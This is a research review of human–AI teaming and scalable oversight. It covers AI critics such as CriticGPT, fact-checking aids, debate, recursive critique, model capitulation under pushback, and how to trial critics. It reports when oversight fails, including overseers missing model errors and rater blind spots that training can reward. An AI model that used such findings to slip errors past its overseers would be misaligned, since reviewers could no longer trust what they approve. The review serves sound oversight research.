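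AI advice seems most likely to make people less accurate when they are more accurate than the AI, since more of the disagreements will then be the AI's mistakes. The two meta-analyses found different results for this case. In the 2024 analysis, when the person was stronger than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. The 2026 analysis found a large benefit when the AI was stronger but none when the person was. Its result may differ because it covered different tasks and ways of working, and it treats this comparison as exploratory.

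The two analyses also differ on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, it made no clear difference whether the AI explained its answers, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more when it did. The radiology trial suggests that the effect depends on the kind of explanation, because step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists more than a list of alternatives with short justifications.

Experiments may not give people a fair chance to learn when to trust an AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and argues that the analysis reached its pessimistic conclusion because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. The result also depends on which years are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that in the studies from 2022 and 2023, human–AI combinations did neither better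 nor worse than the stronger of the human or the AI alone.

Reviews limited to medicine reach similar conclusions. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025) combined 15 studies covering 498 physicians and found that help from a language model improved diagnosis by 0.20 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.29). *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician using AI rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

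These averages may be somewhat too high. In the 2026 analysis, smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people working alone, which can happen when small studies that find little benefit go unpublished. Excluding unusual experiments lowered the average from 0.53 to 0.45, which is still a substantial gain.

About 93% of the variation in the 2026 results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so a positive average doesn't guarantee that a particular tool will help a particular group. A hospital could test a tool by comparing its doctors' accuracy with and without it, on a set of cases where the AI is wrong as often as it is in ordinary use.

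## Do AI critiques help people judge the work of AI systems?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people judge AI work that they couldn't reliably check alone, usually with help from another AI. For example, someone who has to approve a long program might first read a critic's list of possible bugs. The AI that did the work may know more than the person judging it, and the help often comes from a similar model.

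A wrong judgement can let a faulty answer through or reject a good one, and it can also become a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If raters keep missing a certain kind of mistake, training can reward the model for making it.

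### Finding more bugs and inventing more

OpenAI's early work on critics built on 2022 experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) also reports that as models got larger, they improved more at writing critiques than summaries, which suggested that critics might keep up with the models they checked.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and rated critiques of the programs. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them. The researchers then used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

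CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into programs than contractors who reviewed the same kind of code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred critiques by models to critiques by people 63% of the time.

Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques, scoring their quality, and adding a bonus for each passage that a critique commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques. They didn't know which bonus size would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant collecting new data and training a separate model for each size.

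In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their reviews covered serious problems more fully than those of unaided contractors, but no more fully than CriticGPT's own critiques. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than unaided reviews. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to unaided ones more than 60% of the time.

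All the programs in these tests had known bugs, so the study can't show how often an invented bug would make someone reject a working program. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen.

OpenAI researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, other people reviewed the answer with the critique, and 24% of the time they agreed that the problem substantially lowered their rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped, because the reviewers who had critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some of the 24% could also be false alarms that the reviewers believed.

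McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews would produce a better model, but didn't test this. They point out that a critic could add its own consistent biases to the ratings, which might make training worse.

### What should a fact-checker see?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of helping people check facts. Participants judged whether individual sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict.

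The assistant was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. A system could therefore do better by sending these 280 sentences to people and keeping the assistant's verdict on the rest.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the assistant could help people with those 280 sentences. Different groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output. The table shows how often individuals were right or, where the paper gives no percentage, whether they were clearly more or less accurate than people without help.

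| What people saw | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | lower |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | lower |
| Verdict only | higher | no clear change |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
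| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Seeing the evidence, reasoning and verdict made people about 15 points more accurate when the assistant was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, showing all three raises accuracy if the assistant is wrong less than about 47% of the time. Here it was wrong 39.5% of the time, and the overall gain of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

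Only evidence without a verdict clearly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues suggest that a quotation can still be useful when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it. The table may exaggerate some of the other differences, because at least one result marked "no clear change" was very close to statistical significance. Paying people a bonus for accuracy didn't stop them from following wrong verdicts.

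In a later round, after people had gained experience, evidence no longer clearly helped. Unaided individuals judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, while those who saw the assistant's full output, including its confidence, judged only 70.0% correctly (p = 0.004). This fits the break-even rule, since more skilled people make fewer errors. However, the groups in this round could overlap, so the comparison is less reliable than the earlier one.

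The harm was also limited to the difficult sentences. The assistant was usually right across the full set of 1,918 sentences, and people with its help were more accurate on that set than people without it.

### When people catch fewer of the model's mistakes

A person who always agreed with a model would be as accurate as the model but would never catch its mistakes. Overall accuracy can therefore hide a failure of oversight, so it helps to check separately how accurate people are when the model is wrong.

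In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, and showed them the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions used for the final test, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the model got right. It rose 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong, but that gain could be chance (p = 0.21).

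Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but their results don't show people giving up right answers to follow wrong ones. If that had been the main effect, accuracy would have fallen on the questions the model got wrong. Participants also had few right answers to give up, since they answered less than a third of the questions correctly on their own. They did tend to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct, which is evidence of undue influence.

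In a second method, the model divided each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 10 points on fact-finding questions and by 25 points on questions about long texts, though each result came from at most 30 questions. The method didn't help people detect deception at all. For conversations in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model's questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening, and never about the AI's behaviour.

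A larger study found a clearer sign of harm. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was lying. Some people saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order. Others worked through smaller questions from Google's Gemini, many with suggested answers. The table shows the accuracy of a vote among three people.

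| Form of help | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With the smaller questions, people became more accurate overall but caught far fewer of the model's mistakes. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would think oversight had improved. The candidate answers would lower overall accuracy if the model was wrong on more than about 31% of items, and Sonnet was wrong on 35%.

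The help also made people worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans. They recognised 89.7% without help, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with smaller questions. But the help made them better at recognising safe plans.

Seeing alternatives didn't reliably help people notice that the model's favourite answer was wrong. When one of the alternatives was right, people who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test about values, less often than if they had chosen at random. The list was in random order and the model's ranking was hidden, so they can't simply have been picking the top answer, but they may have found the wrong answer more convincing.

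Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused all of the differences. They also judged whether the model was right by using a separate answer from the model, not the advice that people saw. For two of the eight sets of items, the model could search the web when producing that separate answer but not when helping people. On one of these two sets, the candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, and an assistant with web search might have lowered it less.

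Rishub Jain helped lead all three studies, so they aren't independent replications. The latest came partly from Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers started with an initial $11 million grant to continue this work.

### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone. *Confirmation bias* re-analysed the conversations and suggests that the improvement may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

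Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and a model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers those 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, 49 of which are right, they get 79 right in total. This beats the model's 70, even though the person never judged any of its arguments. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the same strategy scores no better than the model alone, and the person catches none of the model's mistakes.

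The evidence for this explanation is indirect. On factual questions, people exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they didn't consult it. But harder questions probably take longer to discuss, so the same pattern could appear even if people were checking the model carefully. The pattern did not appear on questions about stories too long to read in the time available, where people would have known few answers in advance.

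The researchers then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone (p = 0.003). People who also saw the model argue for each option scored 73%, which wasn't clearly different from the model's score. People probably still did better with the model's help than they would have without it, since the researchers had chosen questions on which unaided people would do little better than guessing.

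The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They estimated how likely each option was, saw GPT-4's answer, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, so the suggestions made no clear difference. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Part of the problem was the quality of the suggestions. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

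People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took their failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One participant who couldn't settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

Participants had some ability to tell good answers from bad, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The paper attributes the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. Without a group that researched the questions first, the experiment can't rule out that the sources were misleading or too hard for non-experts to understand.

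### Arguments for both sides

Hearing the case against a model's answer might make people less likely to defer to it. In the fact-checking study, showing people two opposing cases neither helped nor hurt them, possibly because they ignored much of the text. A longer debate helped in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each arguing for opposite claims about little-known technologies, and people then chose between the claims. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Questioning a single copy that argued for one assigned side didn't help.

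The starting score was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the people to begin with a false belief about the topic. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so about half of the gain could have come from the debate simply making people doubt their first answers.

The single adviser was also easy to beat because it argued for the wrong claim as often as the right one, whereas a real assistant would normally give the answer it thought was right. *Confirmation bias* reports that its researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than did a leading model that chose which side to argue. The debate study didn't make that comparison either.

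### Critiques of critiques

If people can't judge an answer directly, they might still be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. A critic reads two answers to a question and gives its own. A second-order critic reads the two answers and two critiques of them, then gives its own answer.

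The researchers first had people play every role on five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions. A second-order critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so they compared it with votes that took about the same amount of work.

| Test | One answer | Vote over answers | Vote over critiques | Second-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
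| Chinese | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Second-order critiques were more accurate than a vote over answers on every test, but they beat a vote over ordinary critiques by an average of only 1.6 points, or one question in 64. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first round of critiques and from combining several people's work. The results give little support to the claim that judging a critique is easier than writing one.

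Next, two Qwen models answered harder questions and criticised their own answers. People who read the models' work were more accurate than the models had been at the previous stage in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. Wen and colleagues conclude that this approach can let people oversee an AI that outperforms them at the task.

But a higher score than in the previous stage doesn't show that the critiques helped, since people may have gained just as much from reading the answers alone. The fairer comparison is between people who saw only the model's answers and people who also saw its critiques. The table shows how many of the 64 questions each group got right, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

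| Test and model | No AI | Two answers | Answers and critiques | Answers and two levels of critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 28 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 72B | 28 | 44 | 45 | 42 |
| English, Qwen 7B | 22 | 38 | 43 | 41 |
| English, Qwen 72B | 22 | 43 | 41 | 46 |
| Total out of 256 | 100 | 159 | 165 | 164 |

Seeing the model's answers led to 59 more correct answers. Adding critiques led to only six more, and adding a second level of critique led to one fewer. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that people benefit from seeing two attempts by a stronger model, but it doesn't show that they benefit from recursive critique.

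The choice of questions also favoured the critiques. Wen and colleagues removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. When the model always gets a question right, a critique can only mislead, so leaving out these questions hides some of the harm critiques might do in ordinary use.

When models played every role, most gained little or nothing from criticism. Given two correct answers, Gemma 2 9B gave a wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with 2% for Qwen2.5 14B. When only one of the two answers was correct, Gemma was right 42% of the time and Qwen 56%.

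## Which features of the critic, the recipient and the task predict harm?

Critics usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing a helpful critic with a harmful one rarely shows which difference mattered. An experiment that changes one feature and keeps the rest the same can show this. Researchers have run such experiments on the evidence a critic supplies and the wording of its objections, but they have only correlations for most other features.

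### The evidence a critic supplies

In their experiment with correct programs, Gao and colleagues varied only the report that came with each program. The table shows how many of 135 revision attempts broke the program.

| What the model saw | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Current result, pass or fail only | 0 | 4 |
| Current results in detail | 5 | 4 |
| A notice that no results were available | 0 | 10 |
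| Neutral text as long as a test report | 2 | 17 |
| Failures from an earlier, faulty version | 12 | 34 |

The outdated failures accurately described the earlier version. One program encodes messages by moving each letter along the alphabet. The faulty version moved letters by 12 places and the correct version by 4. After reading the old failures, the smaller model changed the 4 back to 12 on all five attempts.

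Some of the harm came from simply prompting a revision, since the larger model broke 17 programs after receiving neutral text. For that model, damage was 22 percentage points higher with the outdated failures than with current results, but only 13 points higher than with neutral text. The 13-point difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave the same reviewers different information. Six models judged 122 patches (proposed code changes) from an agent running GPT-5.4, of which 90 were defective. The models first received an unchecked summary of the changes, the requirements and possible omissions, and then the official test results as well.

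| Reviewer | Defective patches rejected | Acceptable patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% → 96% | 66% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% → 100% | 41% → 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

For four of the reviewers, Guo and colleagues also removed unchecked warnings from the summary, so the test results may not explain all of the improvement. But the summary for Qwen2.5 32B kept those warnings, and that model too rejected far fewer acceptable patches.

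The same official tests decided which patches counted as defective, so the reviewers effectively had the correct answers. In practice, a reviewer would have to rely on weaker checks. Guo and colleagues built a system that wrote its own tests and sent unresolved patches to Llama 3.1 8B. The system caught 76% of defects but rejected 66% of acceptable patches. Rejecting a patch that failed one of the generated tests was right 82% of the time, but accepting a patch that passed was right only 30% of the time.

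Less decisive evidence has less effect. Farrag showed reviewers what each program returned for the examples printed in its requirement. The share of correct programs they rejected fell by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.7). With the corrected labels, the reduction was 0.4 points, which could be chance. A capable reviewer can probably work out what a program returns for those examples by reading the code, and a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs.

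External evidence can also do harm if it doesn't answer the question. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, gave four models a retrieved sentence about trivia questions they had already got wrong twice. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while those that didn't corrected at most 12%. When the models had started with the right answer, sentences without it led them to change up to 70% of their answers to wrong ones.

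A system can also use test results to decide when to stop revising. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) had models with 1 to 3 billion parameters revise Python programs using error messages. When the system stopped as soon as a program passed its tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate rose from 46.7% to 57.3%. Without that rule, every round of revision lowered the success rate because the model often broke working programs. However, the rule used the benchmark's own tests, so no program that passed could later break. Early self-correction studies had the same advantage when they stopped revising once the model reached the known right answer.

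Tests that models write can be wrong too. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of several reference programs on hundreds of random inputs, discarded the unreliable programs, and used the rest to create tests. With GPT-5.2, this produced an average of 14.0 misleading reports about correct programs, compared with 113.2 for a different self-correction method. Because the methods differ, the filtering may not explain the whole difference.

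### Does the critic share the writer's errors?

A critic that makes the same mistakes as the writer will approve them. Suppose two models judge the same false claims. The writer wrongly accepts a share p of them, the critic wrongly accepts a share q, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept:

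both wrong = p·q + ρ·√(p(1−p))·√(q(1−q))

In the table, the writer accepts 10 of 100 false claims and the critic accepts 5. The critic objects whenever it disagrees with the writer.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Writer's errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.26 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.36 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

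When two critics are equally accurate, the one that shares more errors with the recipient catches fewer of the recipient's mistakes but also raises fewer false alarms. It is therefore less useful, but no more likely to turn correct answers into wrong ones. Its approval is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

Harm depends more on how accurate the critic is relative to the writer. If the writer accepted 5 out of 100 false claims and an independent critic accepted 10, the critic would on average catch 4.5 of the writer's errors and raise 9.5 false alarms. This fits the code-review results of Xiang and colleagues, where accuracy fell only when the weaker model reviewed the stronger one. Model size is a poor guide to accuracy, though. When Guo and colleagues tested reviewers with unchecked evidence, the one with 235 billion parameters caught fewer defects than the one with 8 billion,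 although it also rejected fewer acceptable patches.

Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been picking randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

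Choosing a critic from another model family may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models using classifiers that read their internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within them.

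A more independent critic can also be less accurate. When Gao and colleagues used models to check programs, the errors of two Qwen models were correlated (0.64), while those of the larger Qwen and a DeepSeek model were almost uncorrelated (0.02). But when each model accepted 70% of the programs, 24% of those DeepSeek accepted were wrong, compared with 4% for the larger Qwen.

None of these studies changed the overlap between two models while keeping their accuracy the same. The formula also assumes that the critic judges the work afresh, but a model looking for faults may object to answers it would have given itself. That happened in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, where a model rejected many of its own correct answers and a reviewer from another family rejected almost none of them.

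### How the objection is worded

Tran also tested how Qwen2.5 7B responds to different follow-up messages after the same first answers to 200 trivia questions. The model had answered 119 correctly.

| Follow-up message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer again, but change only if sure of a mistake | 5 | 0 |
| Answer again, briefly | 12 | 4 |
| The answer seems wrong (no alternative given) | 71 | 12 |
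| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Calls the first answer wrong and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 |
| Calls the first answer wrong and states the correct answer | 15 | 65 |

The bare objection made 60% of the right answers wrong and corrected 15% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the objection raises accuracy only if more than 80% of first answers are wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Under several kinds of pushback, two small models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

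When the message included an answer, its effect on Qwen's accuracy depended on whether that answer was correct. A correct answer fixed most errors, whether or not the message also called the first answer wrong. A wrong answer stated on its own turned 65% of the right answers wrong, but only 25% when the message also called the first answer wrong. A critic that proposes a replacement will therefore do most harm when the replacement is wrong. The losses after a correct suggestion are less worrying, because most of the 15 in the last row were scoring errors.

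The apparent source of an objection also matters. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. On average, the models abandoned the right answer 48.7% of the time, and 55.7% of the time when they were also told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. The rate rose for every model, by 0.5 to 18.7 percentage points.

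However, results from a single phrasing can mislead. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested five versions of each kind of pushback. Models abandoned their answers 0.9% of the time with one version and 25% to 30% of the time with three others. At least half of these apparent retreats were objections to the message. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. Tran guarded against this by testing 27 everyday paraphrases, and messages that stated the correct answer still repaired about ten times as many errors as messages without an answer.

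### Recipients that give in too easily

In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, the most stable model gave up 17.5% of its right answers and the least stable 97.3%. When models challenged one another, the identity of the challenged model explained 77% of the variation in these rates, and the identity of the model that wrote the argument explained 12%. The choice of critic may still matter, because every argument was for a wrong option, so the experiment didn't test how often each critic would be right. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and leaving them on might have made the models steadier.

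Models also differ widely in how they respond to contradiction without an argument. *Certainty robustness* (2026) told three models that they were wrong, whether or not they were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 93 of its 131 right answers, GPT-5.2 lost 30 of 133, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 14 of 169. Each model corrected only 11 wrong answers.

A good recipient should still accept correct criticism. When Tran called an answer wrong and supplied the correct one, Phi-4 corrected 50 answers and Llama 3 8B corrected 48. When Tran supplied a wrong answer instead, Phi-4 abandoned 8 right answers and Llama abandoned 56. Phi-4 was better at distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones, not just less likely to change its answers.

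These comparisons are between whole models, so we can't tell from them which part of a model's training or design made it steadier. Comparisons of other recipients have a similar limit. GLM-4.7 coped better with interruptions than MiniMax-M2.1, and experienced radiologists followed fewer wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones, but the recipients may also have differed in other ways.

### Freedom to leave the answer alone

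Telling a recipient to keep its answer unless it is sure of a mistake seems to prevent some breakages, but it can also prevent repairs. In the trivia test, Qwen lost 12 right answers and repaired 4 wrong ones without that instruction, and lost 5 and repaired none with it. The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier test by Yang and colleagues, in which a prompt stressing confidence lowered the rates of both breakage and repair.

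Allowing a model to return a program unchanged may not be enough to prevent unnecessary edits. Gao and colleagues gave models this option, yet the larger model edited correct programs in 78% of attempts after reading neutral text and in 47% when given detailed current results.

The recipient also needs a reliable way to indicate that nothing should change. When the smaller model received detailed current results, it broke five programs, each time by replying that the work was done and giving no code. Gao and colleagues replayed the attempts with an explicit option to keep the program, and none of the five broke, though the option would have saved only two of the larger model's programs. Xiang and colleagues suspected a related problem in their reviewers, which had to write out a full program every time.

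### The task

A low failure rate predicts harm if the repair and breakage rates stay the same. This follows from the break-even formula, and Yang and colleagues confirmed it by choosing a model's first answers to set its starting accuracy. Between tasks, the repair and breakage rates also vary, which is why Stav and colleagues could find almost no relation between a puzzle type's starting accuracy and its gain from review, and why Reitich's hardest group of problems lost accuracy.

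Critics also tend to do less harm when recipients can check whether an objection is right. An experiment by Guo and colleagues provides causal evidence, because the patches stayed the same while the checks improved. Comparisons between tasks also support this, but more weakly. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models gave up 21% of right answers in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes. However, models could also argue for wrong options more easily in the subjects where they gave up more right answers, so ambiguous questions may explain part of the difference.

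The kind of error also matters within a task. The small models that McAndrews tested often fixed programs that crashed with a specific message, such as one naming an undefined variable, but rarely fixed programs that ran and gave the wrong output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), similarly reports that unaided self-correction remains somewhat useful for explicit constraints that a model can check, but less so for open-ended reasoning.

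When a task has several acceptable answers, a needless change is less likely to break anything. Suppose an objection contains no useful information, and the recipient responds by picking a different answer at random. It does this equally often whether its first answer was right or wrong. If k of n possible answers are acceptable, then:

break-even failure rate = (n−k)/n

With four options and one right answer, the objection helps only if more than 75% of first answers are wrong. If two of the four are acceptable, the threshold is 50%. In both cases, the objection helps only a writer that does worse than random guessing. Trivia questions have so many possible wrong answers that their threshold would be close to 100%. The 80% for Qwen's response to a bare objection is only a little better than that.

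A correct program can often be changed without breaking it. Farrag ran 406 edits that reviewers had proposed for programs labelled correct, and 335 of the edited versions (83%) still passed the tests. No experiment here varied only the number of acceptable answers, and having many acceptable answers doesn't always prevent harm. On the two open-ended mathematical problems that Ann and colleagues used, critique often made solutions worse, because a new solution can be valid and still score lower than the one it replaces.

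### Comparing the predictors

In the table, "causal" means that an experiment changed the feature and kept the rest of the set-up largely the same.

| Predictor | Effect on harm | Support | Main counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated or irrelevant evidence | More | Causal: Gao and colleagues; Tran | Neutral text also led a model to break programs |
| Decisive test results | Less | Causal, but using the answer key: Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B still rejected about half of acceptable patches |
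| Critic less accurate than the writer | More | Mostly correlation: Xiang and colleagues | A less accurate AI helped clinicians spot colorectal growths |
| Critic shares the writer's errors | Fewer repairs; effect on breakages unclear | Formula and correlation: Gorbett and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | One model wrongly rejected 18 of 52 right answers when reviewing its own work |
| Bare objection or wrong alternative | More | Causal: Tran | Phi-4 lost few right answers to wrong alternatives |
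| Recipient gives in easily | More | Correlation: Nikeghbal and colleagues; *Certainty robustness* | Clinicians missed many repairs by ignoring correct advice |
| Freedom to keep the answer | Less, but fewer repairs | Causal, with small or mixed effects: Tran; Yang and colleagues | In Zhang's test, prompts that encouraged keeping the answer still lowered accuracy |
| Low failure rate without a critic | More | Formula and experiment: Yang and colleagues | Qwen-Max gained slightly from a start of 96.1% |
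| Errors that are easy to check | Less | Causal for added test results: Guo and colleagues; correlation across tasks | Codex could run code but still rejected 26 of 143 programs labelled correct |
| Several acceptable answers | Probably less | Calculation and indirect evidence: Farrag | Critiques often lowered scores on problems with many valid solutions |

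## Which safeguards would catch a harmful critic?

The surest way to find out whether a critic does harm is to run the same tasks with and without it and count what changes. A paired trial of this kind has six steps:

1. Pick tasks at random from the work the system will really do, and choose a way to grade them that doesn't depend on the critic.
2. Run every task without the critic and save the results.
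3. Run every task without the critic again. For written answers, give the recipient the saved answers with an empty critique.
4. Run every task with the critic, keeping the models, prompts and limits the same. For written answers, start from the saved answers.
5. Compare the results of steps 2 and 4 to count repairs and breakages. Then compare steps 2 and 3 in the same way, to see how many outcomes change without any criticism.
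6. Use McNemar's test to check whether the gap between breakages and repairs is larger than chance would explain.

McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose outcomes differ with and without the critic. If the critic had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, it broke 13 and repaired three. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

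The test assumes that each pair of results comes from a different task. Gao and colleagues ran each of 27 tasks five times, and in one comparison a safeguard prevented 13 breakages and caused none. Treating the 13 as independent would give a p-value of 0.0002, but they came from only three tasks, and a test that averaged each task's runs gave a p-value of 0.25.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Suppose a critic repairs 2% of all tasks and breaks 4%, lowering accuracy by two percentage points. Two thirds of the changed outcomes are then breakages. The number of changed outcomes that gives an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level is roughly:

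[(1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) / (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 68

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Only 6% of tasks change, so the trial needs about 68/0.06, or 1,140 tasks. In a trial of 50 tasks, this critic would typically break two and repair one. Even if all three changes were breakages, the p-value would be 0.25.

Agents need larger trials because their results vary between runs. Rerunning the Qwen agent that Vasudev and colleagues tested, without a critic, would turn about 11 successes per 100 tasks into failures and about 11 failures into successes. If the same critic's effects were added to this variation, the trial would need about 5,500 tasks. Running each task several times and comparing the averages would reduce the number of tasks needed, but not the cost of running the trial.

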